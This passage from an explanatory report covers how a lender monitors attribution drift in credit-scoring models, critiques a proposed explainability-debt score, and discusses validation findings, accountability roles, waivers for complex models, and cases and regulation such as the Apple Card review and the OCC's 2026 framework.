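The stored applications are the most useful check because their inputs never change. If their predictions change too, someone has changed the model. Clarify users can do the second check with the figures listed in AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, which include an "ExpectedValue" as well as each input's overall SHAP value. If the lender's ExpectedValue fell from 10% to 6%, someone probably loaded the sample of recently approved applicants that the lender uses for refusal notices.

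Here the first two checks find nothing. The hourly plot shows that every applicant since 2 a.m. on Tuesday has zero missed payments, but six of the 20 credit reports list at least one. The bureau had renamed the field for missed payments, and the lender's software had filled the resulting blank with a zero. Predicted risks have been too low for six days, so the lender reruns the affected applications with the correct values to find the loans it should not have approved.

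A daily count of zeros would have caught this fault within hours, without any explanation method. Simple checks like this should run first. Attribution monitoring is more useful when each input looks normal by itself, or when many inputs have shifted and someone has to decide which shifts matter.

Some faults would not show up in either check. If a software error gave each applicant another person's debt ratio, the overall distribution would stay the same and the average contributions might barely change. The lender should therefore compare a few logged values with source documents every week, even when there is no alert.

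If the values match and the change is real, the model may still be working well. The validator then checks whether the new applicants resemble people in the training data. For example, a rise in applicants with four missed payments would matter because the model learned from only 12 such borrowers.

Finding the cause of a change is often harder than detecting it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. The most common complaint, found in 31 of them, is that it is hard to trace a fault to one part of a system, and few tools help with this.

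### Events that call for a fresh validation

Some events should lead to new tests even if no alert has gone off:

| Event | What the lender repeats |
|---|---|
| Refit on new data | Explain the same 500 applications with the old and new models; retest the missed-payments criterion |
| Confirmed shift in applicants | Dependence curves and the test of top-ranked inputs, for the new kind of applicant |
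| Update by a credit bureau, model vendor or explanation-software developer | Predictions and attributions for the 200 stored applications |
| Cluster of complaints | A review of the files, and tests of the input that the complaints mention |
| New cutoff or comparison group | The test of refusal notices |

After a refit, comparing the old and new models' explanations for the same applications ensures that any difference comes from the model. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since retraining can swap the ranks of two correlated inputs with almost no effect on accuracy. The lender could require a full validation if the main reason for refusal changes in more than 5% of the applications that both models would refuse.

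Suppliers don't always announce updates, so the lender reruns the stored applications every week. Because the loan-file assistant's answers vary between runs, the lender runs each stored file through it several times and looks for a change larger than the usual variation.

The lender also needs to define what counts as a cluster of complaints. If it normally receives four complaints a month about wrong debt ratios, it would receive ten or more by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so ten in a month is a reasonable trigger.

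Naveed and colleagues recommend also reviewing the monitor's baselines and alert levels whenever a model, data pipeline, prompt or policy changes. Otherwise the lender might approve a new model in June and receive alerts all summer because the monitor is still comparing it with the old one.

### Computing cost

At the speed Lundberg and colleagues reported for TreeSHAP, computing 500 explanations for the lender's tree-based model takes less than a minute. The version that uses a comparison group takes longer, roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

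Monitoring explanations can cost more when a vendor hosts the model and charges for each query. At SHAP's default of 500 extra queries per explanation, explaining 500 cases a week requires 250,000 queries, and LIME's default would require 2.5 million. At a tenth of a cent per query, that is $250 or $2,500 a week. Nerini and colleagues point out that users have to run methods that involve randomness several times, which can raise the cost further.

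The lender can save money by running cheap data checks every day and explanations only weekly, or only when a data check fails. It can also treat related inputs as a group. It can use fewer queries per case than a refusal notice would need, because some of the random error cancels out over 500 cases.

Using fewer queries per case increases random error, which makes the average size of a contribution too large because errors in either direction count as positive. An input that the model ignores would then seem to matter slightly. If the lender calculated its baseline with 500 queries per case and its weekly figures with 50, the difference in error could look like drift, so both calculations need the same settings.

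Rawal and colleagues' *Rule of Thumb* method needs no extra queries to the system. It fits a single model to predictions the system has already made and uses that model to explain every case. For a language model running on the researchers' own hardware, it could eventually produce 13 million new explanations in the time SHAP took for one. But it can credit an input that is only correlated with one the system uses, so a change in how inputs are correlated could look like attribution drift. The method could serve as an early warning that takes little compute, with SHAP used to follow up, as long as each method's results are compared with its own baseline.

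### Whether monitoring catches faults earlier

It seems plausible that attribution monitoring reveals some faults months before loan defaults would, but there is very little evidence that it does. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled tests | 24 |
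| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Those figures cover every kind of monitoring. Attribution drift received comparatively little attention, and Naveed and colleagues cite three examples for it: a Google blog post, Google's product documentation and a description of an in-house system at LinkedIn. For generative AI, 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites. Companies that sell monitoring have an obvious reason to publish their successes rather than their false alarms.

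Even a live evaluation may not show the lender whether attributions catch anything that simpler data checks would miss. The lender can test this by planting faults in a copy of last year's data, for example by blanking the missed-payments field for 5%, 20% and then all applicants. It then records how soon each monitor raises an alert and how many false alarms it produces in weeks without planted faults. Naveed and colleagues also recommend testing monitors with planted faults or past incidents before use. If the data checks catch every planted fault first, the lender could limit attribution monitoring to refits.

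### Tracking the share of decisions without a good explanation

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes monitoring the quality of explanations as well as their content. Each sampled decision gets a score:

quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the prediction's variation that the top eight SHAP inputs account for. Agreement is Kendall's tau between the SHAP and LIME rankings, and stability is the similarity between this week's and last week's explanations of similar decisions. The "Explainability Debt Score" is the share of sampled decisions whose best available explanation scores below 0.75.

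None of the score's three parts measures whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, so a wrong explanation would pass if SHAP and LIME both repeated it every week. Correct explanations can also fail, because the two methods can disagree when both are right. For example, a decision with coverage of 0.90, stability of 0.95 and a Kendall's tau of 0.33 scores 0.74 and counts as unexplained.

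Pathak applied the debt score to one fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Over a year, the system's accuracy held steady while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Pathak argues that the trend made an audit failure predictable six months ahead.

The published figures don't support this. The score on the day of the audit was below 0.25, the limit that the system supposedly breached. The reported trend is a rise of 0.008 a week, but the scores in the paper rise by only about 0.002 a week. At 0.008 a week, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit in week 36, not in week 50 as Pathak says the method forecast.

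The score also gives too much weight to large transactions. Each week, 40% of the 500 sampled decisions were drawn specifically from transactions above $10,000, which were only 12% of the total. With those in the random part of the sample, large transactions made up about 47%. The formula counts every sampled decision equally, so the score does not measure the share of all decisions that lack a good explanation.

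Pathak writes that enforcement of Article 13 of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026 and that high-risk systems must now explain individual decisions on demand. However, the July 2026 amendment had already postponed that article for uses such as credit assessment. Article 13 also covers what a provider must tell the organisations that use its system, while individuals' requests for explanations fall under Article 86.

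A lender can still track a share of this kind with a better test. If the invented lender's staff repeat its tier 1 test of top-ranked inputs on 500 refusals every quarter and the pass rate falls from 96% to 91%, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Staff can then check what the 45 failed cases have in common.

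## Turning the results into decisions and accountability

If the hypothetical lender's explanations fail a test before launch, or their quarterly pass rate falls afterwards, validators set out the evidence in written findings. A committee or senior manager then decides what to do with the loan-default model, including whether it can be launched or stay in use.

### Writing up a finding

Each finding should cover one fault. If a validator reports an incorrect reason code and a missing software version in one finding, the model's owner gets a single deadline for two unrelated repairs.

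The validator grades the fault by the harm it could do, since a model can miss a pass mark narrowly and still treat people badly. The invented lender uses three grades:

- High: the fault could change a decision about a person or put the lender in breach of the law, and no other check would catch it.
- Medium: the fault could do either, but a test has shown that another check catches most cases.
- Low: the fault affects only records or internal reports.

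Before launch, the default model failed its criterion for missed payments. The validator's finding fits on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Predicted risk can fall when an applicant has missed more payments |
| Model | Default model 1.0, tier 1; will decline applicants above 20% |
| Test | Predicted risk at zero to four missed payments for 5,000 test applicants, with their other inputs fixed |
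| Pass mark (set 4 September) | Risk never falls |
| Result (18 September) | Fail: risk falls between three and four missed payments for 3,900 applicants, and between one and two for 40 |
| Probable cause | Only 12 borrowers in the training data had four missed payments; cause of the other 40 falls unknown |
| Effect | For 310 applicants, a fourth missed payment would turn a refusal into an approval |
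| Severity | High: wrong decisions that no other check looks for |
| Owner | Head of personal lending; the lead developer makes the repair |
| Deadline | Retest by 27 November |
| Decision | Rebuild; no launch until the finding is closed (approval committee, 25 September) |
| Evidence that would close it | Credit bureau records on at least 2,000 borrowers with four missed payments, showing that they default at least as often as those with three; a refitted model that passes the same test, run by the validator; new results for every other tier 1 criterion |

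The closing evidence includes outside data because the developer could otherwise pass the retest quickly just by adding a monotonic constraint. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, tells banks to avoid "reverse-engineering" and other modelling that deliberately favours a desired outcome. A constraint added only to pass a test would be hard to distinguish from such modelling. If the bureau's records showed that these borrowers do default less often, the lender would have to change the criterion and record why.

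The developer's refit will also change the trees, so the model's earlier passes on other criteria no longer count.

### Choosing what happens to the model

When a model performs poorly, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies suggest that banks consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. An explainability finding can also justify limiting the model's use or giving it up. These examples are invented:

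| Outcome | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The model meets every criterion, on enough cases to trust the result | The main reason is right in 470 of 500 sampled refusals, and the pass mark is 465 |
| Approve with conditions | The gap harms nobody while staff close it | An internal report omits the version of the explanation software |
| Restrict use | The failures occur in a group that staff can identify in advance | Explanations fail for self-employed applicants, so officers assess them without the model |
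| Add human review | A trial has shown that staff catch this kind of fault | Officers spot wrong incomes by reading payslips |
| Rebuild | Developers know how to repair the data or design | Predicted risk falls as missed payments rise |
| Replace with a simpler model | The complex model fails a criterion and predicts little better | The boosted model avoids only 8 defaults in 8,000 loans |
| Withdraw | A live model may be harming people or breaking the law, and limits on its use would not stop this | The model uses postcode in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group |

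Human review can take a lot of staff time and still miss many errors, though a committee may be tempted to choose it because it lets the launch go ahead. Suppose the invented lender refuses 2,000 people a month, 100 of them because of a data error. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all the refusals takes 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time officers. If the officers catch 70% of the errors, the lender still wrongly refuses 30 people a month.

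The American agencies also mention overlays, adjustments that staff make to a model's output. The lender could add five percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone with four missed payments. That might correct the decisions, but SHAP values calculated on the unadjusted model would leave out the five points. The lender would have to explain the model and the overlay together, or some refusal notices would give the wrong main reason.

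An organisation needs an alternative in place before it can withdraw a model. A lender that keeps a working additive model can withdraw its boosted model the same day, but a lender with no alternative will be under pressure to keep using a faulty one. CBUAE accepts that a bank may need to reduce the number or complexity of its models to improve the rest. It also requires banks to stop using models with persistent structural faults for decisions and to replace them.

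### Why explainability needs its own pass mark

The committee will also have results for accuracy, fairness and robustness, meaning how well the model copes with unusual or changed data. Averaging them all into one score makes models easy to compare but can hide a failure. These invented scores are out of 100:

| | Minimum | Boosted model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 | 92 | 84 |
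| Fairness | 70 | 88 | 82 |
| Robustness | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Explainability | 70 | 50 | 74 |
| Average | | 80 | 80 |

The averages are equal, but the boosted model is well below the minimum for explainability. If the lender counted accuracy twice, the boosted model would score higher, 82.4 to 80.8, so whoever sets the weights can determine which model ranks first.

Averaging also lets a gain in accuracy offset a loss in explainability, even though the two may affect different people. The lender profits from better predictions, while the applicants who receive wrong reasons are harmed. It makes more sense to require every model to meet each minimum, and to weigh one property against another only among models that do.

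Google, which sells AI services to banks, gives explainability less weight. In *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance*, it argues that regulators should rely primarily on outcome tests. It says explainability helps people understand specific outputs but may not be enough to show that a whole model is sound. That is true, but outcome tests leave out declined applicants, and explanations can partly fill this gap.

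### Who answers for what

Several people contribute to the decision, and each should answer for a different part of it:

| Role | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Developer | An honest account of how the model works and where it fails |
| Business owner | How staff use the model, what it does to customers, and closing findings on time |
| Validator | The accuracy of the tests and the severity grades |
| Approval committee | The decision to accept, limit or refuse the model |
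| Board | How much model risk the organisation takes, and whether managers control it |
| Internal audit | Whether everyone else followed the process, and whether the process works |

CBUAE makes a bank's model oversight committee accountable for all significant modelling decisions and requires it to answer to senior management and the board. The chief risk officer is responsible for models throughout the bank, including those outside the risk department. Validators report their findings to senior management and the board every year. Banks can hire consultants but cannot treat them as responsible for any step.

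Responsibility can also get lost when it passes between teams. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2025) notes in its paper on supervising AI that a data scientist may be responsible for a system at launch, but that responsibility may shift to the business as the system adapts to new customer data. It suggests a matrix of roles for each stage and a structured handover. If the invented lender refits its model every month, it should record in the matrix who can stop a refit that changes the main reason for many refusals.

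Validators' incentives matter as well as their job titles. The American agencies warn of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. A validator whose bonus depends on launching models on time has a reason to rate a high-severity fault as medium.

### Records, and explanations as an excuse

The lender's log of individual cases lets a reviewer reconstruct why the model declined someone. A separate file has to show why the lender was using that model at all. Someone who took no part in the approval should be able to work out from it:

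- which version the committee approved, and for what use;
- what the tests had shown by that date, including failed runs;
- when the lender set each pass mark;
- who accepted each open finding, and why;
- when any exception expired.

When a pass mark was set can affect how a reviewer sees it. The lender had good statistical reasons to replace its test of 95 in 100 refusals with one of 465 in 500, but the change also lowered the required share from 95% to 93%. If the change came after a score of 94%, it would look like a favour to the developer.

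IAIS recommends keeping event logs and records of an AI system's data, training and modifications, which supervisors and auditors can use to challenge the system's decisions. The American agencies say that documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. A single list of open findings lets a board see when an owner has repeatedly missed a deadline.

An accurate explanation can still help people avoid responsibility. A lender that tells an applicant "The model declined you because of your debt ratio" leaves out that managers chose the 20% cutoff, decided to use the debt ratio and accepted the model's known faults. The lender can also shift blame to an officer who has two minutes per case and no authority to overrule the model, because the officer's signature makes it look as though a person made the decision.

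The approval file guards against both by naming the people who made the choices. When a complaint arrives, the lender should be able to identify who can change the decision and which input contributed most to it.

### When a model misses the standard

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that financial authorities allow some complex models that do not fully meet explainability standards. A model would qualify only if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and its explainability gap were limited. Authorities would also consider how risky its use would be.

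They attach safeguards to these waivers. Firms would frequently test the model's stability and repeatability, sometimes through third parties, and keep monitoring its outputs. They might also need stronger data governance and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions, and firms would have to be ready to stop using high-impact models quickly.

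Suppose the invented lender's boosted model would prevent 100 defaults in 8,000 loans compared with the additive model, saving $300,000. It passes every test except the trial with loan officers. Only 14 of the 20 officers with explanations caught at least seven of the ten planted data errors, and the lender required 16. The committee could grant a six-month waiver on these terms:

- Software compares every income and debt figure with the payslip and credit report, and refers any mismatch to an officer.
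- The additive model scores every application in parallel.
- If the two models differ by more than ten percentage points for at least 20 of a day's 400 applicants, the lender switches to the additive model.
- The lender repeats the trial with different officers before the waiver expires.

The first safeguard suits the failure because it catches data errors without relying on anyone to understand an explanation. The circuit breaker should rarely cause a false alarm. If the models normally differ that much for 2% of applicants, chance alone would produce 20 or more such applicants in a day less than once in 3,000 days.

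The proposal depends on showing that the complex model is better, which is difficult without outcomes for declined applicants. If Rudin is right that simple models often predict about as well, few complex models should qualify. A waiver also needs an expiry date, because it may become permanent if nobody wants to give up a profitable model. Even if a supervisor waived a model standard, the lender would still have to give accurate reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

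For models that calculate a bank's required capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain types of risk, or with a stricter output floor. The floor stops a bank's own model from reducing its requirement too far below the standard calculation. Under Basel III, the international bank capital rules, it is 72.5% of the standard calculation. If the standard calculation required $100 million and the bank's model produced $60 million, the bank would need $72.5 million. A hypothetical floor of 85% would raise that to $85 million, limiting the damage if a model that nobody fully understood set the requirement too low.

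The IAIS takes a similar approach with insurers. It says that other measures, such as more human oversight or better data management, may in some circumstances compensate for a lack of explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of the IAIS paper, insurers should document these measures and consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

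In *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), its response to the draft, the Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) warned that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete and hold insurers back. The final wording on compensating controls is hardly prescriptive, so insurers still have to work out how much oversight is enough. According to *Resolution of comments for the consultation on the draft Application Paper* (2025), the IAIS made only a limited number of additions, partly to keep the paper concise.

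A more serious objection is that human oversight may be weakest where the model is hardest to understand. IAIS notes that limited access to a bought-in system's code and training data can make oversight less effective, and suggests backup systems, automatic checks on inputs and outputs, and a "kill switch". These seem more dependable than asking staff to watch a system they cannot understand, but they only work for faults that someone has anticipated. A limit on premium increases would stop an insurer's model from tripling a customer's premium, but not from charging one group slightly too much for years.

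### Models from outside suppliers

IAIS expects insurers to oversee a third party's AI as closely as if they had built it themselves. It suggests that their contracts could cover:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data;
- regular independent audits;
- ethical principles that match the insurer's own;
- service levels for monitoring performance;
- how the vendor updates and retrains the model.

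The ethical commitment is probably the least useful of these, since a breach would be hard to prove. A lender should also ask for a full list of inputs, notice before each update, and access to old versions for as long as customers can complain about past decisions.

A lender that is allowed to send its own cases to a vendor's model can run many of the tests without seeing inside it. Testing 5,000 applicants at five numbers of missed payments takes 25,000 queries, which costs $25 at a tenth of a cent each. The lender can also compare approval rates between groups and rerun stored cases to detect unannounced updates. It should check that its licence allows bulk testing. It can't easily rule out that the vendor trained the model on information recorded after the loan decision, so it also needs the dates of the training data.

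The Emirati rule is much stricter, because it treats a third-party model as not fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Even the developer of a language model might not meet this standard, since attribution graphs leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. A more workable reading would require a bank to understand the model well enough for the proposed use, including when it fails. The strict wording does help banks negotiate, because a vendor that refuses to explain its model loses the sale.

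The Houston school district used a vendor's software to score teachers on their students' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The vendor kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

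### Cases in which the evidence mattered

Explanations helped Goldman Sachs, the issuer of the Apple Card, defend itself when New York investigated the card. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that the bank had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they filed joint tax returns. He said a customer service representative could say only that "it's just the algorithm".

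New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Goldman Sachs could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, debt, income and missed payments. The department still criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

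The reasons for individual decisions showed how spouses who shared their finances could get different credit limits, but only the comparison across all applicants could clear the bank of discrimination. The dispute might have stayed much smaller if the first representative had been able to give those reasons.

A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described Smart Check, an interpretable model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. In tests, the model, an explainable boosting machine, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it. Officials could read the model's curves, but they needed group comparisons and a pilot to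 find these problems.

In a July 2025 settlement, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for overseeing its AI models and to report regularly to the Massachusetts attorney general.

### The OCC's new framework and its critics

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November, and Better Markets criticised it the same month. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. It discloses in the framework that it wrote the text with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

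The OCC tells examiners to focus on what could happen if an AI system fails. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among several factors that a bank may consider when rating risk, along with customer impact and whether a decision is reversible. The framework sets no enforceable requirements.

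NJTODAY.NEWS reports that Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain why a model had denied someone credit. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. But the OCC gives examiners no specific test of whether a bank's reasons for refusing credit are accurate.

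The OCC also says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI. For a boosted credit model like the invented lender's, examiners would rely mainly on the April guidance, which mentions interpretability measures only in passing. Better Markets' complaint therefore applies at least as much to that guidance.

Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, objects that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC does discuss the board, but says only that the board "may" set an appetite for AI risk and name accountable executives. Elsewhere the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says banks need not define a separate risk appetite. These statements are consistent, but they give banks little guidance on what their boards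 should do.

American policy may still change after the agencies ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI. According to Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability*, Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models.

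Supervisors may also get better tools from Project Noor, in which the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements is developing prototypes that would let them apply explanation methods to a bank's model and test its fairness and robustness. Supervisors could then choose the method and comparison group themselves, leaving the bank less freedom to pick a convenient explanation. They would still need access to the model, and staff who could interpret the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training those staff will be difficult, because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.
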